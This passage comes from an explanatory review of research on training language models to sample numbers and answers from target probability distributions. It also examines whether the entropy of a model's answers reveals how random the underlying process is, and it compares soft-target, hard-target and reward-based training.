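Before this training, none of the models produced all ten numbers in 1,000 draws, and the entropy of their answers was between 1.5 and 2.7 bits. After it, the entropy was 3.3 bits for all three, the value for a uniform choice. For random first names, the target was a sample of 200 names from US birth records. The trained models gave 442 to 490 different names in 1,000 draws, up from 129 to 225, and most of their answers were not in that sample. A sample of 1,000 from the birth records contained 714 different names.

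The training also changed how the models answered requests it had not covered. After learning the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, Llama 2 chose almost uniformly from 1 to 45, even when the wording was new. In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained the models on five of six kinds of request (names, countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations) and tested them on the sixth. Answers became more varied in every case, though for countries and fruits the gain was clearly smaller than after training on those requests directly.

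These tests across different kinds of request measured variety, and the target distributions for numbers were all uniform, so the tests do not show whether the models could follow unequal probabilities.

*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses random numbers to illustrate a different approach. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize its reward, so if every number from 1 to 100 earns 1 point, a model that always answers 42 gets a perfect score. The paper's method, based on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), trains the model to produce each answer with probability proportional to its reward. Since the rewards are equal, each number should come up 1% of the time.

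### Turning a distribution into token targets

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) extended the training to many non-uniform distributions. They gave the model a distribution and its parameters, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and standard deviation, and asked for exactly one number. They compared two ways of training the model.

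The soft-target method calculates the correct probability of every next token. The researchers list the valid answers, split each into tokens, and add an end marker. They then arrange the results in a prefix tree, whose branches show which tokens can follow each beginning. A token's target is the total probability of the answers that begin with the text so far plus that token, divided by the total probability of all answers that begin with the text so far.

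Suppose that the answers 1, 10 and 12 should have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that the model writes one digit per token. The tree then gives these targets:

| Text so far | Targets for the next token |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | "1": 100% |
| 1 | end: 50%, "0": 30%, "2": 20% |
| 10 | end: 100% |
| 12 | end: 100% |

The three answers, 1, 10 and 12, all begin with 1, so the second token determines which one the model writes. The end marker is needed because without it, the probability of writing 1 would include the probabilities of 10 and 12.

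Training penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these targets and the model's token probabilities. If the model gave the three options after 1 probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, the penalty at that point would be

0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.08) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.02) = 0.56.

The hard-target method draws answers from the target distribution and uses them as ordinary training examples, so it needs no tree. A single example, such as 12, pushes the model towards always writing 12. But over many examples the answers appear in the proportions 50, 30 and 20, and the average loss is lowest when the model reproduces those proportions.

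A hard target carries less information than a full set of probabilities, so Baldelli and colleagues used 1,988 training steps for hard targets and 189 for soft targets. When they gave both methods the same number of steps, the results were statistically indistinguishable. The prefix tree is therefore convenient but not required, and a developer who can only draw samples from a target distribution can still train a model on it.

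### Results on unfamiliar distributions

Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 24 families of distributions. They then tested the models on 12 new families, including a biased coin, a choice among six outcomes with stated probabilities, and Gaussian mixtures with up to four peaks. They made 1,000 separate calls per request, with reasoning switched off. To make errors on different scales comparable, they divided the Wasserstein distance by the width of the middle 90% of the target distribution. The table gives the median error over the new families for four of the models.

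| Model | Before training | Soft targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.332 | 0.154 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 |

The error typically fell by a factor of two to four. The improvement for GPT-OSS looks larger than it was because a few absurd answers, including one of about 10³¹ for a count that should average 1, roughly doubled its starting error.

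The trained models were still not good samplers by a strict standard. In 1,000 draws from a Gaussian, a perfect sampler would have an error of about 0.012 on this measure, while the best of these models had a median error of about 0.1. But the models had learned to do more than spread their probability evenly, because an even spread cannot match targets with such different shapes. Most of them also predicted ordinary text at least as well as before, which would be unlikely if training had flattened their probabilities everywhere.

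Training beat the methods that leave the model unchanged. String Seed of Thought, one of those methods, was less accurate overall than training and took more computation per draw. The untrained model beat both trained versions only for the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results.

The earlier training recipe by Zhang and colleagues improved three of four models on these distributions. After that training, the error in the models' token probabilities was still 2.7 to 5.7 times larger than with the new methods, although the training used seven times as many steps. On Zhang and colleagues' own tasks, each recipe did better on two of the four models when the tested task was not in either recipe's training data. Training on many mathematical distributions evidently helps most with mathematical distributions.

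### From numbers to cities

The training answers were all numbers, so requests for words are a harder test of whether the skill transfers. Baldelli and colleagues used 102 requests such as "Name a random city" and sampled 100 answers to each. With soft targets, the share of distinct answers rose from 6% to 40% for Gemma 3 27B and from 11% to 49% for Qwen3 14B. The share rose significantly for eight of the 12 models but fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models.

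These requests have no target distribution, and counting different answers does not show whether the answers are real cities. NoveltyBench, which scores answers for both variety and quality, gives some evidence on quality. Eight models' scores improved, but GPT-OSS's score fell from 3.8 to 2.2 on a ten-point scale after training with soft targets, even though its answers had become more varied.

The researchers also repeated Zhao and colleagues' test with medical multiple-choice questions. With soft targets, the TV from an even spread of correct answers fell from 0.28 to 0.18 for Qwen3 14B and from 0.17 to 0.06 for GPT-OSS. But seven models, including GPT-OSS, wrote fewer questions in a usable format, and the TV counts only the usable ones.

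### A reward for each answer

Supervised training requires target probabilities for individual tokens or a supply of correctly sampled answers. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the model's own answers. Arabi and colleagues adapted group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers, and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

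This works well for mathematics, where a program can check each answer, but a single "heads" from a 70/30 coin is neither right nor wrong. If every answer instead gets the same score, based on the whole group's distance from the target, the model learns nothing, however good or bad the group is, because subtracting the average leaves zero for every answer. For example, a group with five heads and one tail has a TV of 0.13 from 70/30, so each answer receives −0.13, and the average is also −0.13.

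Arabi and colleagues first tried splitting 256 answers into four subgroups and comparing the subgroups' scores. The median TV on most training targets started and ended at 0.55. The signal is weak because overused and underused answers in the same subgroup receive the same credit.

The group score can also give the wrong model a higher reward. Suppose one outcome should appear 90% of the time and 64 rare outcomes share the other 10%. A model that always gives the common outcome has a total variation distance (TV) of 0.100 from the target, while a perfect sampler averages 0.106 over 64 draws because of chance. The first model therefore earns the higher reward.

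Their solution, the witness advantage, gives an answer x the reward

2 × (q(x) − share of the other answers that are also x),

where q(x) is the target probability. The reward is positive if the rest of the group contains too few copies of x and negative if it contains too many. The table works this out for a 70/30 coin and a group of six.

| Group | Reward for heads | Reward for tails | Heads, minus average | Tails, minus average |
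|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 3 tails | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 4 heads, 2 tails | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 heads, 1 tail | −0.20 | 0.60 | −0.13 | 0.67 |
| 6 heads | −0.60 | – | 0 | – |

With five heads and one tail, each head has four heads among the other five answers, so its reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.2. The single tail has no other tails among the other five, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. Training subtracts the average reward of −0.07 from each and makes tails more likely. Four heads and two tails, the closest six flips can get to 70/30, cause no change.

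The method works on average because the other answers are independent draws from the model. If π(x) is the model's probability of x, the expected reward is 2(q(x) − π(x)). The squared distance between the two distributions,

Σ (π(x) − q(x))²,

has a derivative of 2(π(x) − q(x)) with respect to π(x), which is the expected reward with the opposite sign. Increasing π(x) in line with the reward therefore moves down the slope of the squared distance, which is zero only at the target.

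Arabi and colleagues don't count an answer's match with itself, because doing so would push the model towards repetition. Subtracting the group's average brings some of this bias back. Their formula implies that groups of six would train the model towards 75% heads instead of 70%, while the groups of 64 they used would train it towards 70.3%.

### What the reward achieved

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 80 targets from five families in about one hour on a single graphics processor. They compared training with the reward to supervised training on the same targets. The table gives the median excess TV and scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and IFEval (a test of following instructions). The first two columns leave out the Zipf family of distributions.

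| Training | Training targets | New parameters | New families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.477 | 0.483 | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised | 0.053 | 0.094 | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward per answer | 0.101 | 0.161 | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Supervised training was more accurate on families seen in training, while training with the reward was slightly more accurate on new ones. The drop in error from 0.589 to 0.376 is a 36% reduction, compared with 19% from choosing the best temperature for each target.

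The gain on new families was also uneven. Excess TV fell from 0.606 to 0.139 for the logarithmic series, whose probabilities decrease steadily as the values increase from 1, as they do in two of the training families. It rose slightly, from 0.615 to 0.623, for the number of boxes left empty when balls are dropped into them at random. Resemblance to the training targets probably explains part of this difference. The prompt format also mattered. Prompts for the new families listed the valid outcomes, and when the researchers added such lists to the training prompts, the reduction was 24%.

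One variant of the reward used only the sign, +1 for underused answers and −1 for overused ones. It did about as well as the full reward on most targets but failed on Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes. Its median TV there ended at 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward. An outcome that should appear 0.1% of the time is either absent from the other 63 answers, and so counts as underused, or makes up at least 1.6% of them, and so counts as overused. The same is true of an outcome that should appear 1% of the time, so the model cannot learn the difference between them from the sign alone.

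The other variant rewarded valid answers and variety without using any target. It raised the excess TV on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.663. Some targets require less randomness than the model already has. When asked to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the untrained model gave heads a probability of 68%. The full reward reduced this to 4%, which is still eight times too high.

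The reward worked better on more practical tasks. Arabi and colleagues trained the same model on prompts that stated the colours in an urn or a country's answers to an opinion question and asked for one draw. Over three runs, this training removed 80% to 92% of the excess TV on new prompts of both kinds. It also removed 61% to 72% on prompts that stated book preferences, which were not used in training. These targets had at most six options, which makes them easier than most of the mathematical ones.

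The tasks came from the Spectrum Suite, which Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Spectrum Tuning*. The paper proposes supervised fine-tuning on samples so that a model covers the full range of valid answers. This approach is similar to using hard targets.

### What the training costs

Supervised training looks much more harmful in the experiment by Arabi and colleagues than in the one by Baldelli and colleagues. In the first, it lowered the model's scores by 10 percentage points on MMLU and 23 on IFEval. In the second, the effects on a suite of five short tests were mixed. The overall score of Qwen3 14B rose from 0.68 to 0.72 with both soft and hard targets, while that of GPT-OSS fell from 0.46 to 0.33 with soft targets and 0.39 with hard ones. MMLU scores rose modestly on average. Each test has only 100 questions, so small changes may be due to chance.

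Differences in training probably explain much of the disagreement. In their supervised run, Arabi and colleagues changed all the weights, with no penalty for moving away from the original model and a learning rate five times the one they used for reinforcement learning. Baldelli and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which limits how much the model can change. Zhang and colleagues also used adapters, for at most 50 steps. According to Arabi and colleagues, Zhang's team reported little change on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

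Arabi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune the supervised run to preserve other abilities, and that its losses reflect their procedure as well as the objective. The table therefore does not show that reinforcement learning is inherently safer. A fairer test would give the supervised run the same penalty and a similar learning rate. Reinforcement learning may still have some advantage, because it adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, whereas supervised training can push the model towards answers it would hardly ever write. But reinforcement learning on urns and opinions also lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points, more than the researchers attribute to chance.

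Baldelli and colleagues found the clearest loss on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, where scores fell substantially. They suggest that training on numbers without reasoning makes models write shorter answers, which lowers scores on problems that need several steps. Arabi and colleagues trained on equally short answers but tested only MMLU and IFEval, so they could have missed a similar loss. If Baldelli and colleagues are right about the cause, adding worked solutions to the training data might prevent the loss.

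### Large models, free text and unstated targets

The largest model in these experiments has 27 billion parameters, and the reward for each answer has been used in training only at 1.5 billion. Baldelli and colleagues turned reasoning off, and Arabi and colleagues limited training answers to 24 tokens. Neither study shows that a model would still sample correctly after reasoning at length, as many current assistants do.

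The reward gives no training signal when every answer in a group is the same, which is likely with a strongly collapsed model. In the worked example, a group of six heads gives no signal because each answer earns −0.6. GPT-4o favours the likelier option of a 70/30 request so strongly that a group of 64 would almost never include the other one. The small Qwen model started with much more variety. Supervised training avoids this problem because its targets contain both options even if the model never produces the second. A short supervised phase before reinforcement learning might help, though neither study tested that combination.

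Both approaches are difficult to apply to free text because they treat answers as distinct items with known probabilities. In a group of 64 poems, probably no two are identical, so the share of matching answers would be zero for every poem. Arabi and colleagues propose comparing answers by similarity and using example texts as the target. The outcome would then depend on the similarity measure. If the measure were based on topic, 64 poems on different subjects could score well even if they all had the same rhyme scheme.

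There is some evidence that training helps when the prompt doesn't state the target probabilities. Arabi and colleagues left the probabilities out of their urn and opinion prompts, so the model had to work them out from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country. Training reduced the excess TV by 56% to 69%. In the opinion questions, part of this gain could come from spreading the answers more evenly, since equal shares can come fairly close to real survey results. The researchers also knew the correct proportions and could measure the error.

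Baldelli and colleagues concede that when the probabilities are given explicitly, a random-number generator is exact and takes less compute. They see training as most useful when the target distribution is only implicit and the valid answers are hard to list. But such requests often have no agreed target. To train a model to name random cities, for example, someone would first have to decide whether every city should be equally likely or larger cities should come up more often.

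## What output entropy says about randomness in the world

Training a model to sample correctly requires someone to know the target distribution. When nobody knows it, someone could try to estimate how random a process is from the spread of a model's answers. This assumes that when a model has learned that a process is random, the entropy of its answers equals the entropy of the process. If a model gives the same answer a hundred times to one question and splits its answers evenly on another, the second question would then seem to be about a more random process.

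The entropy of a model's answers doesn't always match the randomness of the process it is asked about. Models that can describe a fair coin, for example, often answer heads nearly every time. Entropy could still be useful if high values reliably indicated some randomness, or if it were at least higher for more random processes. Whether either is true depends on what else changes the entropy of a model's answers.

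### What changes entropy while the process stays the same

A fair coin always has an entropy of 1 bit, but the entropy of a model's answers depends on the settings and wording of the request, as the table shows. The last two rows use answer shares from the experiments by Zheng and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues. The rock-paper-scissors figures are limits because they are calculated from the share of rock alone.

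| What changes | Choice | Entropy of the answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Coin flip, 85% heads at T = 1 | 0.19 at T = 0.5, 0.61 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 2 |
| Language | Fair coin, GPT-5.1 | 1.00 in Chinese, 0.14 in Spanish |
| Order of options | Rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4o | at least 0.99 with rock first, at most 0.48 with scissors first |

None of these changes affects the coin or the game. Post-training also changes output entropy, usually lowering it for single random answers. Habits in the training text, such as a preference for certain numbers, can lower it too.

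Ignorance can push entropy up, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday.

### One reading with several causes

Suppose a model predicting a coin flip answers "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30%. The entropy of its answers is 0.88 bits, which matches the coin's entropy if the coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model that is unsure which of two cities someone was born in could also split its answers 70/30, with the same entropy.

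In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) separate these cases by splitting the cross-entropy into H(p*), which they call the aleatoric uncertainty, and KL(p*‖p), which they call the epistemic uncertainty. Here p* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's.

The table gives both parts for four questions on which a model splits its answers 70/30. All values are in bits.

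| Question | Entropy of the answers | H(p*) | KL(p*‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that lands heads 70% of the time | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Birthplace, 70% on the right city | 0.88 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Birthplace, 30% on the right city | 0.88 | 0 | 1.74 |

Any score calculated only from the model's distribution is the same in all four rows. Tomov and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any distribution a model gives over K answers, the true distribution could be identical, making the divergence zero. But the only right answer could also be the one the model gives the lowest probability, which is at most 1/K. The divergence would then be at least log₂ K bits, or 2 bits for four answers.

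Entropy is much more informative when every question has one right answer. H(p*) is then zero, and the divergence is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. With two possible answers, an entropy of 0.88 bits means the model gives neither more than 70% probability, so the divergence must be at least 0.51 bits.

If a model's average loss is low, its low-entropy answers are likely, though not guaranteed, to be right. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.5 bits on questions with two possible answers, and on half of them it gives one answer a probability of at least 97%. Each confident mistake adds at least log₂(1/0.03), or about 5.1 bits, to the total loss, so such mistakes can make up at most 10% of all questions. At least 80% of the confident answers must therefore be right. This argument does not apply to coin flips, because a good model should not be confident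 about them.

The term "epistemic uncertainty" is slightly misleading here. A model that answers heads 99.9% of the time has a divergence of about 4 bits from a fair coin, even if it can state that heads and tails are equally likely. The divergence measures how far the model's answers are from the true distribution, not whether the model lacks knowledge or fails to use it. The claim about entropy concerns models that have the knowledge.

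### Valid answers with the wrong probabilities

The experiment by Toney-Wails and Wails directly tests the claim, because both of their models, GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model, correctly described the distributions when asked. The researchers show this with example conversations rather than a scored test, but the distributions are simple. They sampled five replies to each version of each request and told the models to respond only with the result, so no explanation could influence the answer. The table gives the average entropy of the token probabilities in bits, first without and then with a phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random".

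| Request | Target | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 1.00 | 0.0002 / 0.008 | 0.0001 / 0.02 |
| Play rock-paper-scissors | 1.58 | 1.29 / 0.66 | 0.50 / 0.15 |
| Roll a die | 2.58 | 0.28 / 0.45 | 1.24 / 1.16 |
| Spin a roulette wheel | 5.25 | 3.39 / 3.34 | 2.04 / 2.1 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 5.29 | 0.89 / 2.98 | 0.14 / 1.1 |
| Draw a playing card | 5.70 | 2.44 / 3.49 | 0.29 / 0.06 |
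| Pick a book of the Bible | 6.04 | 2.19 / 3.22 | 0.85 / 1.8 |
| Pick a bingo ball | 6.23 | 2.9 / 3.0 | 0.72 / 0.8 |
| Throw a dart at a map | 7.96 | 3.47 / 3.0 | 0.99 / 1.0 |
| Pick a month and day | 8.51 | 2.85 / 3.8 | 0.87 / 1.04 |

Even with the added phrase, every entropy was more than 30% too low. The phrase helped GPT-4.1 with Shakespeare plays but made its rock-paper-scissors throws more predictable. It also made DeepSeek almost certain to draw the seven of hearts.

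The measurements understate the entropy of the requests with many options, partly because the services return only the 20 most probable tokens. Answers that span several tokens are also harder to measure. If a model writes "June 14", the service shows the alternatives to 14 after June but not the days the model might have chosen in other months. The coin flip has the largest relative error, and neither problem affects it because it has only two short answers.

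GPT-4.1's near-certainty about "heads" is a good sign if the user only wants a valid result of a coin flip, but not if the user wants a fair flip. Toney-Wails and Wails therefore recommend scoring validity and probability either separately or in one combined score. Separate scores seem better, since a combined score would not show whether validity or probability had failed.

A similar objection applies to uncertainty scores in general. *Position* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that most of them measure how consistent a model's outputs are, not whether they are correct. For example, a model that always answers heads is perfectly consistent, whether or not heads is the correct answer.

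### Questions with several right answers

Many ordinary questions, such as a request to name a renewable energy source, have several right answers but involve no random process. Developers use uncertainty scores to flag answers that are probably wrong, and on questions like these the scores can make a good answer look doubtful.

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, were among the first to test this. They wrote 2,042 questions that require a list of answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics and common sense. They rated each uncertainty score by its AUROC, the chance that it is higher for a randomly chosen wrong prediction than for a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50%. On general knowledge, the AUROC of entropy in Qwen1.5-7B fell from 72% for questions with one answer to 64% for those requiring a list, while in Mistral 7B it stayed at about 69%. On common-sense questions,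 Mistral's fell from 64% to 54%.

Yang and colleagues concluded that entropy and the consistency of repeated responses remained useful despite the losses. Their comparison has two weaknesses. The two kinds of question came from different data sets, so the list questions may have been harder. The models also wrote all the answers in one response, where each answer depends on the ones before it.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoided both problems by rewriting the same material as two questions, one with a single right answer and one that asked for any one of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Human annotators checked the questions and corrected or rejected faulty ones, which left 539 pairs. The researchers used the pairs to test 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

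For each score, they discarded the most uncertain answers first, up to 75% of the total, and measured how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. A result of 1 means the score ranked answers as well as possible, and 0 means it did no better than discarding at random. The table gives averages over the five models for four of the scores.

| Uncertainty score | One right answer | Several right answers |
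|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 |
| Semantic entropy (entropy over meanings, not wordings) | 0.589 | 0.429 |
| Semantic density (probability combined with similarity of meaning) | 0.644 | 0.392 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 |

All 16 scores got worse. Goloburda and colleagues explain why this happens to probability-based scores. If a question has N equally good answers and the model spreads its probability evenly over them, each answer has a probability of 1/N and an uncertainty of log N, which is 3 bits for eight answers. The uncertainty is also 3 bits if the model spreads its probability evenly over eight candidates and only one is right. Consistency-based scores have the same problem, because a model that has learned all eight answers will vary its responses.

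Both studies tested whether individual answers were valid, so a model could do well without getting the proportions right. Tomov and colleagues tested the proportions, which required a true distribution for each question. They estimated it by counting how often English Wikipedia supports each answer. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, a split of 67% to 33% with an entropy of 0.91 bits. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, a set of questions with several possible answers.

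They then took pairs of questions and checked how often the question with the higher uncertainty score also had the larger divergence from the true distribution. Guessing gives 0.50. The table shows the results for semantic entropy, with the base model before the post-trained version. TriviaQA, the comparison set, has one accepted answer per question.

| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
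| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.57 |

Other kinds of score also failed. One that measured disagreement among three models fell from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to about 0.50 on MAQA. Scores trained on the models' internal activations reached at most 0.65 on MAQA.

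For the questions with the most evenly spread answers, the relationship reversed, and higher entropy went with smaller errors. This makes sense because a model that concentrates on one answer must be far from an even distribution. High entropy is therefore a warning sign when a question has one answer, but a good sign when it has many equally common ones.

These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, even though the two teams used some of the same questions and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Entropy can help identify invalid answers without showing whether the valid ones have the right probabilities.

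The Wikipedia counts are a questionable standard, however. Elsa's name appears about twice as often as Anna's, but no process in the world selects a princess with those probabilities. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown models approach such counts as training data grow. Counts from two other text collections mostly matched theirs, so the counts are stable, but they may still be the wrong target. The proof that entropy cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty does not depend on the counts.

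### When the model chooses during its reasoning

Entropy measured at the final answer can understate how much a reasoning model's answers vary between runs. Suppose half of a model's runs settle on heads during the reasoning and half on tails, and the chosen side then has a 99.9% probability as the final token. The entropy of that token is about 0.01 bits in every run, but the answers across runs have an entropy of 1 bit.

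For an answer A and the reasoning R before it, the two measurements are related by

H(A) = average of H(A | R) + I(A; R).

H(A | R) is the entropy left in the answer after the model has written its reasoning. I(A; R) is the mutual information, or how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. In the example, the first term is 0.01 bits and the second is 0.99. A researcher who reads only the final token's probabilities measures only the first term, and so would mistake a perfectly fair sampler for one that always gives the same answer.

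The 0.99 bits also aren't a reliable measure of ignorance. Researchers who combine several models use the same formula, with the choice of model in place of the reasoning, and often treat the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues show how this can fail. If three models are each certain of a different outcome and the three outcomes are equally likely, the mutual information is at its maximum of 1.58 bits, even though the average of their predictions matches the true probabilities exactly.

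Yang and colleagues observed a related effect in older models. On reasoning tasks, the models became overconfident once they had given a first answer, which made their later probabilities less useful. Goloburda and colleagues did not test reasoning models, so their results may not apply to those models.

Token probabilities can fail to match the frequencies of repeated answers, even without any reasoning. In Toney-Wails and Wails's experiment, DeepSeek rolled a 4 in all five replies to the plain die request, although the average probability of its answer was 0.3. Five draws at that probability would all give 4 about once in 400 attempts. The service may have sharpened the probabilities before drawing.

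The entropy across runs is therefore the better measure of what users receive, but it requires many calls. With five calls, the measured entropy cannot exceed log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, even if every answer is different, while a fair draw from a pack of 52 cards has 5.7 bits.

### Small errors in long texts

Entropy becomes even harder to interpret when the output is a long text, because a model can predict text very well and still have the wrong entropy. Suppose the true text is a fixed passage of 100 tokens, which has an entropy of zero. A model reproduces it 99% of the time and otherwise writes random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Its total loss on the true passage is −log₂ 0.99, or 0.014 bits. The entropy of its output is

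0.08 + 0.01 × 100 × log₂ 50,000 = 15.7 bits,

where 0.08 is the entropy of the choice between copying and random writing. For a passage of 1,000 tokens, the loss would still be 0.014 bits, but the entropy would be 156 bits.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proved a general version of this result, which Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, restated in January 2026. Let ε be a limit on the model's average error per token, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. T is the length of the text and M the size of the vocabulary. After mixing a small share ε of random text into the model's distribution q, to rule out zero probabilities, they show that

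|H(p, q) − H(q)| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (T log M + log(1/ε)).

H(p, q) is the model's loss on real text, and H(q) is the entropy of the text it generates. The two should be nearly equal in an accurate model. With ε = 0.01, the right side exceeds the largest possible entropy, T log M, after about 50 tokens, so the formula no longer rules anything out. This is a worst case, so an accurate model can still have the right entropy over long texts, but its accuracy does not guarantee it.

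Real models did go wrong in this way. Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a loss of about 4.6 bits per word on real text, while the entropy of its own text rose to about 5.9 bits per word. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found the same upward drift in newer base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. They estimate that using ten times as many parameters reduces the error by only about 11% on ordinary text, compared with about 50% on computer code.

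Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens are responsible. A model that happens to write a token it has seldom seen must continue from an unfamiliar text, where it makes further errors. If the frequency of the token ranked i is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing a token seen only once in training falls with the number of training tokens m as

m^(1/α − 1).

For code, α is about 1.5, so ten times as much data would cut this chance by roughly half. For prose, α is close to 1, so more data would hardly change it.

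Ahmed and Singh propose a correction that makes a token less likely if the text after it would have high entropy. Its strength has to be set using real text or a larger model's output, so the method can produce the right entropy only if someone already has a good estimate of it.

### Base models, stated percentages and rankings

Entropy may be a better guide to randomness in the world when it is measured in base models. Their single random answers are usually less concentrated than those of assistants, so their entropy is often closer to that of a fair process. Results from Tomov and colleagues give limited support for using base models. On AmbigQA, semantic entropy ranked errors better in the base versions of Gemma and Qwen than in the assistants, but even the best result, 0.67, means that about a third of the pairs were in the wrong order. For Llama, post-training made almost no difference.

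A base model may have too little entropy when it picks a number and too much when it writes a page. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers the entropy of long texts, and that the largest tuned models end up with too little. Even a perfect base model would reproduce the entropy of what people write, which may differ from the entropy of the event they write about.

A model's stated probabilities are a more promising source of information about randomness in the world. A model that writes "heads 50%, tails 50%" has described a process with 1 bit of entropy, whichever side it would choose. Such statements are hard to check for real events, because most events happen only once and a single outcome doesn't reveal its probability.

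*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem with simulated cases. In one, the model reads a memo about a company's cash flow, debts and customers and reports the probability that the company will default within a year. The company's characteristics fully determine the outcome, but the memo leaves some of them out. The exact answer is the total probability, given the memo, of all the hidden characteristics that lead to default, which is 12.3% in one example. A model that reported 20% would diverge from that answer by 0.03 bits, and one that reported 50% would diverge by 0.46 bits.

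For each case, Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 example memos with known outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra had the smallest average error on simulated decisions about scientific papers, and Sonnet 5.5 had the smallest on loan defaults and on audits for hidden messages. The study shows that researchers can check reported probabilities case by case, but it does not test whether a model's repeated answers would match those probabilities.

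The simulation also shows a problem with the original claim, which is that "the entropy of the process" has no single value until we specify what the observer knows. The company's default has an entropy of 0.54 bits for a reader of the memo, but zero for someone who knew every characteristic. A model may have more or less information than the person who asks.

A stated percentage also doesn't show why a model is uncertain. A model can report 50% because a coin is fair or because it has no information about whether a company defaulted last year. It can add an explanation in words, which is an advantage over an entropy score alone, but the studies described here did not measure how reliable such explanations are.

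Entropy may rank questions usefully even if its values are wrong. Across the ten requests by Toney-Wails and Wails, target and measured entropy had a rank correlation of 0.72 for GPT-4.1 and 0.19 for DeepSeek, calculated from their averages with the "fair" or "random" wording. A correlation of 1 would mean the order was exactly right, so GPT-4.1's entropy tended to be higher for requests with more possible outcomes. Both figures are uncertain because there were only ten requests, and counting the possible outcomes would have given the right order without a model.

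The evidence is stronger for ranking answers by how likely they are to be wrong. In the test by Goloburda and colleagues, semantic entropy still scored 0.429 on questions with several right answers, compared with zero for a random ranking. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, likewise found that six uncertainty scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones. They then trained a separate error predictor for each kind of question and combined the two using a label or an estimate of the question's ambiguity. This method and a related one improved some scores by more than 10 points on the rejection measure that Goloburda and colleagues used, where a perfect ranking scores 100.

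The improvement depends on information that entropy mostly doesn't provide. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to detect ambiguous questions using only the semantic entropy of a Llama model's answers. This method had an AUROC of 50% to 56% on three data sets, hardly better than guessing. Using the model's internal activations worked better on AmbigQA, with an AUROC of 71% to 73%, but wasn't consistently better on the other two. A user who sees only a high entropy score would still need to find out whether the question has one right answer or several.
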